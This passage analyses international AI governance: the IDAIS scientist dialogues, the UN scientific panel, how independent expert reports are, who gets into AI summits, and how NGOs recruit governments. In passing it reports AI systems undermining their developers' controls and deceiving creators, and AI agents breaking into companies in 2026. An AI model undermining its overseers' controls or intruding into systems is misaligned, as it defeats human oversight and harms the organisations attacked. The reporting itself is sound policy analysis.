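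The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are private meetings at which scientists from China and the West agree on joint statements. Bengio founded them with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Diplomats call such meetings track two. The participants know officials but don't represent them, so they can sign statements their governments would not. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* gives the statements from the first four meetings, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the fifth.

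- **Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023.** Just before the Bletchley summit, the scientists called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance.
- **Beijing, March 2024.** They proposed banning the development of AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power or deceive its creators, or that helps people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.
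- **Venice, September 2024.** They called AI safety a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it, including those who contribute nothing. They asked for agreements on emergency preparedness, a framework in which developers show that their systems are safe, and research into verifying such claims.
- **Shanghai, July 2025.** They wrote that some systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their developers' controls. They asked for mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that others can verify, and systems that are safe by design.
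- **London, 2026.** They warned that people with minimal technical capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and asked states to coordinate against cyberattacks and biological misuse.

The London text focuses on misuse by non-state actors. This may be the easiest subject for the United States and China to cooperate on, because neither has to accuse the other.

The Beijing statement is the easiest to trace in later policy discussions. Two months later, at the Seoul summit, Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, cited it when urging governments to agree on red lines. Zhipu AI, whose chief executive had signed the statement, was among the companies that promised at Seoul to set risk thresholds. However, Concordia's founder also takes part in the dialogues, so the citation is only partly independent, and Zhipu's chief executive may have held these views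 before he was invited to Beijing.

The evidence about governments is weaker still. The organisers report that Chinese officials responded to the red lines with enthusiasm. Digital Watch's *Western and Chinese researchers identify ‘red lines’ to prevent AI existential risks* took the officials' attendance as a hint of tacit support, but attending commits an official to very little. In the Venice statement, reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the scientists suggested making market access conditional on compliance with global standards. Macron argued for something similar two years later, but nothing shows that he got the idea from them.

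### Pugwash, and who paid for it

The obvious precedent is the Pugwash Conferences, at which Soviet and Western scientists met to discuss nuclear weapons. The first took place in 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton, who was born there, paid for it and lent his house. Eaton openly courted Soviet leaders and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960, which helped American critics portray the meetings as a Soviet front. The organisers turned to other funders. Soviet participants came through the Academy of Sciences, a state body.

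The influence of the Pugwash conferences is better documented than that of the AI dialogues so far. In September 1962, American and Soviet participants proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, which could detect underground nuclear tests without foreign inspectors living on site. Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December, bringing the scientists' proposal into negotiations between leaders. But the two governments could not agree on inspections, and the test ban treaty of 1963 did not cover underground tests. The conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, one of their founders.

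The comparison is imperfect because nuclear physicists had worked for governments, which needed them and owned the bombs, while most people who build frontier AI work for companies. An IDAIS statement can therefore reach the relevant ministers without reaching the people who decide which models to train.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution on 26 August 2025. Its 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity, according to *AI explained*, a guide by the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC).

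The selection rules are meant to keep any one country from dominating the panel. The Secretary-General proposes candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The General Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026 over the objection of the United States. Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa became co-chairs.

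The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* (2026) in July, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Like the International AI Safety Report, the panel's reports are meant to record scientific agreement and disagreement without prescribing policy, but their scope is much wider, covering the opportunities of AI as well as its risks. The panel is also to publish shorter thematic briefs between its main reports, which should suit a subject that can change considerably in a few months.

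In 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* proposed giving governments more control through an advisory council that could change the wording of the panel's reports by a two-thirds vote, with notes recording dissenting opinions. The aim was to make governments feel that the reports were theirs, but the reports would have contained text that experts had not chosen. The UN instead left the writing to the panel's members.

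The wider mandate is probably closer to what governments want to know than a mandate limited to catastrophic risk would be. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that consultations before the Geneva meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

### Four tests of independence

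The independence of AI experts depends on their access to models, as well as on who pays them, who appoints them and whether they have the right to publish. A lab that decides what outsiders may examine can influence their conclusions without paying them.

| | International AI Safety Report | IDAIS | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Mainly the UK government, through the secretariat | Host organisations and their donors | The UN, and so largely its member states |
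| Who appoints? | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate the advisory panel | The founders and organisers invite participants | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who grants access to models? | The labs; the writers rely mostly on published research | The labs; some participants work for them | The labs; members have no power to demand access |
| Who controls publication? | The chair and writers | The scientists who sign | The members |

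All three do best on publication. The dialogues are the furthest from government, but their funding is the hardest to check because their website names the hosts of each meeting but not the donors. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) notes that the main organiser, the Safe AI Forum, began as a project of FAR.AI, an American research non-profit. Some hosts are close to the Chinese state or to industry. The Beijing Academy of AI was a partner in 2024 and the Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2025.

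None of the three passes the access test. The Report's writers can't run experiments on unreleased models, so they depend on what labs and outside researchers choose to publish. They mark references from AI companies with an asterisk so that readers can see how much a claim relies on company sources. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also reviewed the 2026 draft. Their review helps catch errors but also lets them argue for softer wording, and readers can't tell which comments the writers accepted. Technical evaluators who work with labs get more access, but the labs set the terms.

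### Can a campaigner chair a neutral report?

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. He also signed the 2023 pause letter, the extinction statement, the 2025 call to ban superintelligence and all five IDAIS statements. LawZero, the non-profit he founded, is on the Canadian list of Paris Call signatories. Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN five months before her appointment to the panel.

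Critics can question the review's impartiality without accusing anyone of dishonesty. The review depends on hundreds of small judgements about which studies to include and which risks deserve a chapter. Its chair, Bengio, has publicly warned that AI may cause human extinction, so his reputation is at stake in those judgements. Critics can point to the 2026 edition, which narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the first edition had covered. The writers explained that they had consulted widely and wanted to complement the UN panel, but critics can reply that Bengio also co-chairs that panel.

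A scientist's title in one role also lends authority to their work in the other. The signatory lists of the IDAIS statements from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai identify Bengio as chair of the International Scientific Report. A reader could easily conclude from this that the Report supports the red lines, but it endorses no policy.

The main reply is that people who have studied a danger closely will usually have formed an opinion about it. Excluding everyone who has spoken publicly would favour experts who keep their opinions to themselves, and readers can at least allow for a bias they know about. There is also some evidence that the process restrains the chair, because the Report is probably less alarming than what a campaigner would have written alone. In July 2025, Bengio signed the Shanghai statement that some systems could already undermine their developers' controls. Seven months later,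 the Report he chaired described similar behaviour in tests, but it concluded that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control and treated a plateau in AI progress as plausible.

Some of the restraint may come from colleagues. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton was a senior adviser, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers. Both are prominent sceptics of predictions that superintelligence is imminent. Other safeguards are several rounds of review, a ban on recommendations and a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the chair's views. The UN's rules also require disclosure of interests and a second co-chair, though both co-chairs are campaigners, so the second is a limited check on the first.

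These measures protect the text better than its reputation. A government that dislikes the findings can still ignore the review process and point to advocacy statements the chair has signed. Chairs could reduce the problem by leaving their official titles off such statements, which would have almost no downside, or by signing none while in office, which would deprive campaigns of some of their most persuasive supporters.

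### A closed network?

Overlapping membership also means that when the 2026 Report, an IDAIS statement and the UN panel all warn about the same risk, a minister has heard from fewer independent experts than it seems. All four IDAIS founders worked on the Report, Bengio as chair and the other three as senior advisers.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) is a qualitative study of the wider community from which many such experts come. The community's founding ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. The study covers four places where the community shapes its members and develops its knowledge: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues argue that these reinforce one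 another. A student might discover the ideas in a reading group, take a job at a lab because of them and then read safety research on the community's forums. Members end up in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they influence the public debate.

Money helped the community grow. In 2022, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded many of its projects through the FTX Future Fund. The fund dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt later that year, but the community survived. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study to describe close-knit networks that share jargon, rely heavily on trust and reputation, and risk becoming an intellectual monoculture.

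This kind of study can show how a community maintains its beliefs, but not whether those beliefs are false. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine in depth parallel groups such as AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on present harms. Without a comparison, it is hard to say whether AI safety is unusually closed or typical of young fields.

Co-authorship gives a rough comparison of how insular AI safety and AI ethics researchers are. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed a network of 4,564 authors who had each written at least two papers in either field. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field, so ethics researchers also work mostly with each other. However, co-authorship may simply reflect an interest in the same problems, and the method leaves out anyone who published only one paper.

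The criticism of being closed applies more to some of the three bodies than to others. IDAIS signatories come closest to Haas's definition of an epistemic community, since they share fears, causal beliefs and policy aims. But they include Chinese academics and officials whose careers owe little to effective altruism. At least seven of the Report's 24 writing group members worked for small organisations that specialise in advanced AI or extreme risks, such as Forethought, Epoch AI and Apollo Research. That is a lot for such a small community, but it is well short of a majority, and the writing group as a whole disagrees too much to be one epistemic community.

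Opening the work to outsiders would help more than replacing one set of experts with another. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code that would have researchers document their methods and publish their materials so people outside the network could check their claims. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) would give the task of finding agreement to one of the largest machine learning conferences, where most participants have no stake in the safety community. Even that paper thanks Bengio, for his special role in connecting research with policy, and several people who advised on or reviewed the Report.

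## Summits and who gets into the room

The people who convene a meeting have power over even much stronger guests, because they usually choose who comes, what the guests discuss and who writes the first draft of the final text. Guests can object to a sentence in the draft but find it harder to add a missing subject, and people who aren't invited can do neither.

Britain used this power openly in 2023. Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government published the five objectives it wanted participants to work on. Its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) said the guests would be a small number of countries, academics, civil society representatives and companies that had already done some thinking in this area. That rule favours organisations that already share the host's interests. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported that Matt Clifford,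 who helped lead the preparations, attributed the limit to the small venue and the wish for a tightly focused meeting.

An NGO that claims to have taken part in a summit could mean any of four things. It may have attended, so its staff could listen and perhaps speak. The organisers may have consulted it, with no obligation to act on its answer. It may have helped draft the text, by proposing wording and learning why others rejected it. Or it may have helped decide, so the text could not pass in the same form without its consent. These levels of involvement don't always build on each other, since thousands of people can answer a consultation without attending the summit.

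NGOs rarely get to decide, though the French think tank Renaissance Numérique points out in *AI Governance* (2025) that they can vote in some standards bodies. It finds that they generally have the most influence when an issue first gets onto the agenda and when people review the results, and much less when an institution approves the decision. At a summit, even their early influence is small if the host prepares the agenda in private.

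### Bletchley and Seoul

Civil society was less well represented at Bletchley than the guest list first suggests. The list, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 46 entries under academia and civil society, compared with 40 companies and related bodies and 27 invited governments. But at least 17 of the 46 were universities or parts of universities, and one was a British public agency that funds research. Only six were based in Africa, Asia, Latin America or the Middle East, and none was a trade union.

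The organisations that protested to Sunak, including union federations that represent tens of millions of workers, called the summit a "closed door event" (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). Mozilla and the AI Now Institute backed the protest although both were on the guest list, so the complaint was about more than being left out.

Guests' opportunities to take part depended on the day. On 1 November, they joined roundtables with ministers and companies. For 2 November, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* scheduled the prime minister to meet "a small group of governments, companies and experts". Governments and leading labs agreed a plan for testing new models that day, according to Hughes's *UK AI Safety Summit* (2023).

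The roundtables came too late to change the Bletchley Declaration. Countries signed it the same day, so officials must have settled the wording beforehand. Britain published the points from the roundtables separately, as chairs' summaries. Most civil society guests were therefore consulted to some extent, but there is no sign that they helped draft the declaration.

The Seoul summit, six months later, was smaller. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 18 companies and related bodies and nine academic and civil society bodies, six of which had also been on the Bletchley list. These counts are rough. The list may be incomplete, because it has 20 governments but 27 countries signed the ministers' statement, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The Technology Innovation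 Institute in Abu Dhabi also moved from the academic list at Bletchley to the company list at Seoul.

CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* describes how the leaders met online with a select group of company representatives on the first day. Civil society figures joined the ministers in person on the second day.

### Paris and New Delhi

France consulted far more people before the AI Action Summit of February 2025. Five organisations, including The Future Society and the French Digital Council, ran an online platform where people could discuss proposals and vote on them. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025) report in *Civil Society* that two public consultations drew more than 11,000 contributions from around the world. Both writers advise a Sciences Po centre that helped to organise the consultations.

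The 11,000 contributions are evidence of interest in the subject, but not of influence on the summit's statement. Renaissance Numérique reports that participants strongly supported robust regulation, yet the statement was not binding. Policymakers seldom tell people who answer consultations what happened to their answers, so outsiders can't know whether the contributions changed the statement.

France also created a steering committee and working groups with members from outside government, which brought civil society closer to drafting. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) judged that the impact of these groups varied, and added that the organisers restricted access to the main event.

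India's AI Impact Summit of February 2026 was the first that people could attend without an invitation. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports 600,000 participants, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley. The Indian figure is hardly comparable with the other two because the summit was open to the general public. More usefully, the Indian government set up working groups and expert groups in advance and put civil society sessions on the official programme.

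But on the fourth day, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke before heads of state and company executives, the organisers kept civil society out. Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, criticised the exclusion on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had scheduled in a far-off room as the last session of the last day. She also noted that the summit's dates clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

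Hickok and colleagues, whose organisations ran an accredited event that week, wrote that India had granted inclusion rather than negotiated it. In practice, the host could withdraw it on the most important day.

More than 90 countries signed the Delhi declaration, which recognises the value of a multi-stakeholder approach. The Indian government had its own reasons to talk about inclusion and democratising AI, though civil society groups might count the multi-stakeholder wording as a success. Hickok and colleagues were disappointed that the declaration doesn't deal properly with human rights or provide a way to track whether countries keep their promises.

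Civil society had no part in decisions at any of the four summits. Labs usually have more access to leaders. In June 2026, according to Brookings, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies to a working lunch with G7 leaders. Summits need labs to attend, but that doesn't justify excluding the labs' critics.

### From safety to action to impact

The titles of the summits moved from safety to action to impact, and their subject changed too, beginning with South Korea. Just before the Seoul summit, Song Sang-hoon of South Korea's science ministry said the hosts would promote safety, innovation and inclusion, "expanding beyond AI safety alone", according to The Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*.

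France shifted the focus to AI's immediate effects and to "public interest" AI. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro observed that world leaders used their speeches in Paris mainly to promote their own countries' industries. The new American administration was hostile to regulation. India wanted wider access to AI resources and infrastructure. It also promoted "AI sovereignty", roughly a country's ability to run and control its own AI, as a goal middle powers could pursue together.

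Many civil society groups had also wanted a new theme. The organisations that protested in 2023 asked leaders to help people who lose a job or a loan because of an algorithm. The theme changed, but mostly towards investment and national champions. Alanoca and Okolo think the later summits sidelined social impact and solidarity, which had never been central.

In the UN's 2026 consultations, it was mainly governments that put capacity-building ahead of safety. Safety in that exercise covered more than frontier risks, but the result still suggests that ministers, rather than the wider range of attendees, drove the summits' shift away from safety, and that including more NGOs would not have pushed it further.

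### The meetings around the summits

NGOs also run their own meetings, usually in the same city and week as the official summits. Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes, co-founders of The Future Society, started AI Safety Connect alongside the Paris summit in February 2025. It aims to meet every six months, at the AI summits and the UN General Assembly.

At AI Safety Connect's UN meeting in September 2025, the director of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large American AI companies, shared a panel with an executive of UCloud, a Chinese cloud company. Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* also lists Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, among the speakers. A year later Finland's president helped to launch the leaders' call, but there is no evidence that the meeting contributed to it.

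In New Delhi, AI Safety Connect worked with the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a scientific and professional society that Stuart Russell leads. The association has several thousand members and holds an annual conference. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records a session with Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, and ministers from Singapore and Malaysia. The moderator asked whether governments should prioritise an international centre for responding to AI incidents. Cormann preferred to start with coordinated incident reporting, which might grow into such a centre. On the same panel, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI, called for slowing the race between labs.

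The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and human rights groups, ran a two-day programme in Delhi with the Centre for Communication Governance at the city's National Law University. Researchers and NGOs met behind closed doors on 16 February, and officials and companies joined them on the 17th. Sarkar (2026) reports in *Multistakeholderism in AI Governance* that about 120 people spoke in more than 21 sessions, and that some of their subjects, such as privacy harms in AI models, might not have come up at the summit. The Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* reports that the organisers also brought close to 50 academics and civil society leaders from the Global Majority to Delhi.

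Such meetings have a large advantage over official ones because nobody has to agree on a text. A minister can explore an idea without committing a government to it, and two rivals can discuss a problem without their diplomats arguing over wording. Some sessions use the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. Speakers can also criticise the host, and the organisers can continue discussion of a subject between summits, which have no permanent secretariat.

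The drawback of side events is that no official has to act on what is said there. A busy programme of them may even make it easier for a summit's host to exclude civil society from the main meeting, because the host can point to the programme as proof that civil society had its say. NGOs also choose their own guests and depend on their own sponsors. In Delhi, AI Safety Connect's sponsors included FLI, which Tallinn co-founded, and Sympathico Ventures, which was founded by Eileen Donahoe, the panel's moderator. The organisers thanked the sponsors publicly, but paying for a meeting can evidently help someone get onto the stage at an NGO event too.

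### Does a small, closed summit work better?

Supporters of small summits argue that negotiators make concessions more easily without an audience, and that a short guest list keeps the conversation on one subject. Critics reply that people with similar interests will naturally agree on whatever suits them. Protesters in 2023 thought this was true of the Bletchley summit.

The four outcomes give both sides something:

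| Summit | Size | Countries that signed the main text | United States signed? | China signed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | About 100 people | 28 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | 50 listed governments and organisations | 10 (leaders), 27 (ministers), plus the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris, 2025 | Over 1,000 people | About 60 | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 600,000 recorded participants | More than 90 | Yes | Yes |

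Measured by signatures, the most open summit, Delhi, reached the widest agreement. But governments negotiated all four texts among themselves, without the crowds who came to Delhi. No host has fully tried letting outsiders into the drafting, so the table can't show what would happen if one did.

The small summits seem to have achieved more if agreement means specific plans. Bletchley led to a testing plan and a shared scientific report, and companies made their safety commitments at Seoul. The Delhi declaration has more than three times as many signatories as Bletchley's, but it is broad and voluntary. Size may not explain the difference, though, because the United States changed government between Seoul and the Paris summit in February 2025, and a closed meeting in Paris would have faced the same American objections.

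The critics are right that Bletchley neglected present harms. The Declaration mentions bias and privacy as matters needing attention, but its plans for cooperation concern frontier risks. Whether a summit addresses present harms seems to depend more on the host's choice of topics than on the number of guests. According to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) programme, ministers at the small Seoul summit were to discuss jobs, energy use, disinformation and bias, whereas the very large Delhi summit produced a declaration that human rights groups found weak.

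Bletchley's focus on the risks of frontier systems also looks better chosen now than it did in 2023. The protesters called those risks speculative, but in 2026 AI agents broke into real companies. The protesters were also concerned about people who were already losing jobs and loans to algorithms in 2023, and none of the four summits produced a binding commitment to help them.

### What the UN did about access

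The UN tried to design a more open process for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All member states could attend, and NGOs, companies and universities could apply for accreditation. According to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, the UN did not admit people who came only in a personal capacity. This excluded experts, and people harmed by AI systems, if they belonged to no organisation.

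The UN's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, held consultations for six months before the Dialogue. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group, according to Aneja and Gupta's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The co-chairs asked for views on how to structure the Dialogue as well as on AI. They also invited organisations from outside government to offer to co-chair thematic discussions, Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reported. This gave outsiders a chance to influence the agenda before it was fixed, which Bletchley's critics had lacked.

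Attendance was high, but sources give different figures. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the co-chairs' written summary gives more than 3,000 participants, 163 country delegations and over 1,000 organisations from outside government. The co-chairs had earlier spoken of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries at a side meeting, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200. Some of these figures may be for registrations. Guterres said that every country had a seat at the table for the first time, but by the co-chairs' written figures at least 30 member states sent no delegation. The United States sent a White House adviser to speak but took part only at working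 level.

In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions welcomed the Dialogue but found that it underrepresented women and Indigenous peoples and offered few chances to talk directly with governments. Their practical requests include help with visas, confirmation for everyone on the speakers' list, and at least two weeks' notice when a panel changes.

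The Dialogue ended with a summary by the co-chairs, which nobody had to negotiate or sign. Governments and NGOs were more equal there than at the summits, but mostly because neither had a text to decide on. Aneja and Gupta complain that there is no clear path from this input to action, and that participants hardly discussed AI in warfare or domestic surveillance. The UN has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

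### Getting to Geneva

An open invitation helps only those who hear about it and can afford to come. Paola Gálvez Callirgos surveyed 85 organisations in Africa, Latin America and Asia for *Pathways to Inclusion* (2025). Of these, 42 worked on AI governance through academic partnerships and 22 through multi-stakeholder forums, but only eight took part in international negotiations. The main obstacles were a lack of money, technical expertise and information about opportunities. Nearly half of the organisations had more than 50 staff, so the survey probably understates the difficulties small ones face.

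Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities. It will take place at the Palexpo centre on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is responsible for its direction. The government expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and has promised that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political outcome (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026).

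Human rights have become less prominent in the Swiss plans. In November 2025 they were to be one focus of the summit, according to Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025). In August 2026 the government announced two priorities, prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Human rights could fit under the second, but NGOs will have to argue for including them.

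Switzerland is planning a series of consultations and other events called "Road to Geneva", open to civil society, researchers and companies. The August announcements set no rules for who may enter the leaders' sessions or help draft a final text, and they include no travel fund for participants from poorer countries.

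## Recruiting governments

An NGO with a seat at a summit can talk to governments, but a government joins a coalition only when someone with the authority to commit it decides to. For a joint statement, that is usually the head of government or the foreign minister, advised by a few officials. Most NGOs can't easily get a meeting with these people, so they look for others who can reach them. They may persuade legislators one by one, supply drafts and expertise to small foreign ministries, build a core group of friendly states, or press a reluctant government through other governments.

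### Legislators, one by one

An NGO that works through parliament usually begins by asking voters to write to their legislators, who pay attention to letters from their own constituents. Its staff then ask to brief the legislator or an assistant on the risk, and end the briefing by requesting something small, such as a signature on a public statement. Each signature makes signing less risky for the next legislator, especially if the names come from several parties. Once the list is long enough, the NGO asks the signatories to question ministers, call a debate or propose a bill. It hopes that ministers will eventually find it easier to join an international effort than to keep explaining why they haven't.

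ControlAI is an NGO that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI*, in August 2026, it reported that since November 2024 it had briefed the British prime minister's office and more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Germany. By its own count, more than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers supported its campaign. ControlAI also said it had helped tens of thousands of people contact their representatives, and it partly attributed British lawmakers' support to the thousands of messages they had received.

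The British supporter count is the easiest of these figures to check, because ControlAI publishes the names and anyone listed by mistake could object. The 125 supporters include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, but they make up fewer than one in ten members of the two Houses of Parliament. Some may have signed without a briefing, so dividing supporters by briefings would not give a success rate.

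The headline figures don't include any laws, bills or debates, so they can't show whether the campaign changed what any parliament did. A legislator's support also doesn't commit a government. British and Canadian ministers can sign a political statement without asking parliament, and they can ignore backbenchers who want them to sign one, even if there are many.

The leaders' call of September 2026, described below, is a rough test of whether ControlAI's campaign works. Of the four countries where ControlAI had briefed lawmakers, Canada and Germany signed at the launch, and Britain and the United States did not. Finland and Norway, which launched the call, are not among the four. One statement can't settle the question, particularly since ControlAI wants a prohibition and the statement doesn't include one. But ControlAI reports more supporters in Britain than anywhere else, and even a large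 group of sympathetic legislators was evidently not enough to get Britain to sign at the launch.

Working with legislators may bring results later, because they often outlast governments and a briefed opposition member may become the minister responsible. Legislators can also be useful after they have been ministers, as with Camrose, because they can then say things that serving ministers can't.

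### Drafts and expertise for small ministries

A small country has the same vote in the UN General Assembly as a large one, but it may have only one diplomat to cover AI along with several other subjects. An NGO can help by explaining the technical background, then summarising what other states want, and later suggesting wording. If the government likes the wording, its diplomats present it as their country's proposal. Other delegations then have to respond to it, which they would not have to do if it came from an NGO.

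In a well-known precedent from climate diplomacy, lawyers from FIELD, an environmental law organisation in London, advised the Alliance of Small Island States in the early 1990s. In 1994 the alliance put forward the first draft protocol in the talks that led to the Kyoto Protocol, calling for industrialised countries to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005. The cuts agreed at Kyoto in 1997 were much smaller, so the help gave the islands much more influence over the agenda than over the result.

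The red lines campaign has only partly followed this approach, because it gave the diplomats it dealt with no finished text to present.

Small states have reasons to be careful with help from outside advisers. An adviser with a cause may recommend wording that suits the cause better than the country, and a ministry without its own experts may not notice. Opponents can also dismiss the country's proposal as the work of foreign activists. The ministry can protect itself by asking who pays the adviser and getting a second opinion, although that may well come from another NGO.

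### A core group of friendly states

To build a core group, an NGO first looks for a few governments that already care about the subject and have little to lose. It brings their officials together privately to agree on a short text. One or two of these governments then present the text as their own and invite others, usually starting with neighbours and allies. Governments find it much easier to accept an invitation from another government than from an NGO, because they know how to deal with each other and may want a favour in return. The NGO's work then becomes less visible, which makes its contribution harder to establish later.

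FLI has tried this with autonomous weapons. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office, the Red Cross and The Elders, according to a summary published alongside a statement by FLI's Aguirre. Ministers and UN officials there called on states to begin negotiating a binding treaty in November, but that month's conference in Geneva put off a possible accord until 2028. A core group that gathers support and then takes its text to a forum that works by consensus still needs the agreement of the states it was trying to get around. The group behind the landmine treaty avoided this by leaving such a forum.

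### The boomerang

The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described the fourth route in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). They called it the boomerang pattern, because a campaign leaves a country and comes back as pressure from outside:

1. A group inside a country wants its government to change course, but the government ignores or represses it.
2. The group gives information to allies abroad, usually NGOs.
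3. The allies persuade their own governments, or an international organisation, to take up the matter.
4. Those governments put pressure on the first one.

One of their cases was Argentina after the 1976 military coup. Families and human rights groups could learn nothing from the courts about people soldiers had abducted. They and Argentine exiles gave testimony to organisations such as Amnesty International. The United States cut military aid and held up a loan, and in 1978 the junta agreed to admit inspectors from the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. Abductions fell, though perhaps partly because the military had by then crushed most of its armed opponents.

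American AI campaigners could try the same thing. At the UN in September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, and campaigners can turn to sympathetic governments abroad. But those governments would need leverage over the United States. Keck and Sikkink distinguish material leverage, such as aid, trade or votes, from moral leverage, which works by shaming a government that cares about its reputation. The United States needs nothing from Norway or Finland comparable to the American weapons and loans that the Argentine junta wanted.

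Campaigners may have more leverage over companies, because labs want to sell in Europe. If European governments made market access depend on safety conditions, the labs might accept them, or might ask Washington for common rules to avoid facing many different ones. They might equally ask Washington to threaten tariffs.

The boomerang is even harder to use on China, where the first two steps are dangerous. A Chinese group that supplied foreign NGOs with material against its own government would risk being shut down. That risk is a good reason for the scientists' dialogues with Chinese participants to rely on persuasion.

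Keck and Sikkink also found that campaigns do best when they can show bodily harm to vulnerable people and a short chain of responsibility. The Hugging Face attack had a short chain, from OpenAI's agents to the company they broke into, but it did not physically injure anyone. Extinction would harm everyone, but it hasn't happened, so campaigners have no testimony from victims to present.

### A coalition without states

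The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI shows how hard recruitment can be for a small organisation. It is named after the American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear energy under an international authority, which failed in the UN because the Soviet Union refused to give up its veto. Rufo Guerreschi, who runs the coalition, started it through the Trustless Computing Association, an NGO in Geneva. The association says that six NGOs announced the coalition on 10 September 2024, but Guerreschi (2025) dates the launch to 18 December in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*.

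The original plan, set out in the Trustless Computing Association's *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative*, was to recruit NGOs first and then states. The coalition hoped to have three to seven states by December 2024 and at least 15 to 30 by November 2025. Their delegates would hold a constituent assembly, modelled on the convention that wrote the US constitution in 1787, to design a world organisation for AI. Votes would at first be weighted by population and GDP. Guerreschi argued that ordinary treaty talks would fail, as they had over nuclear weapons, and that other states would refuse strict controls they had not helped write.

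To attract states before the United States and China joined, the plan offered temporary advantages to the first seven states and labs, along with a share in a public-private AI lab costing over $15 billion. The association then had two full-time volunteers and was looking for $80,000 to cover its work in 2024, so foreign ministries had little reason to believe it could deliver the lab.

The Trustless Computing Association reported meetings with several interested states, especially from Africa and Europe, and with ambassadors in Geneva. It also reported "formal interest" from the UN mission of a large regional organisation. It did not name any of them as having joined, and no state is known to have joined since.

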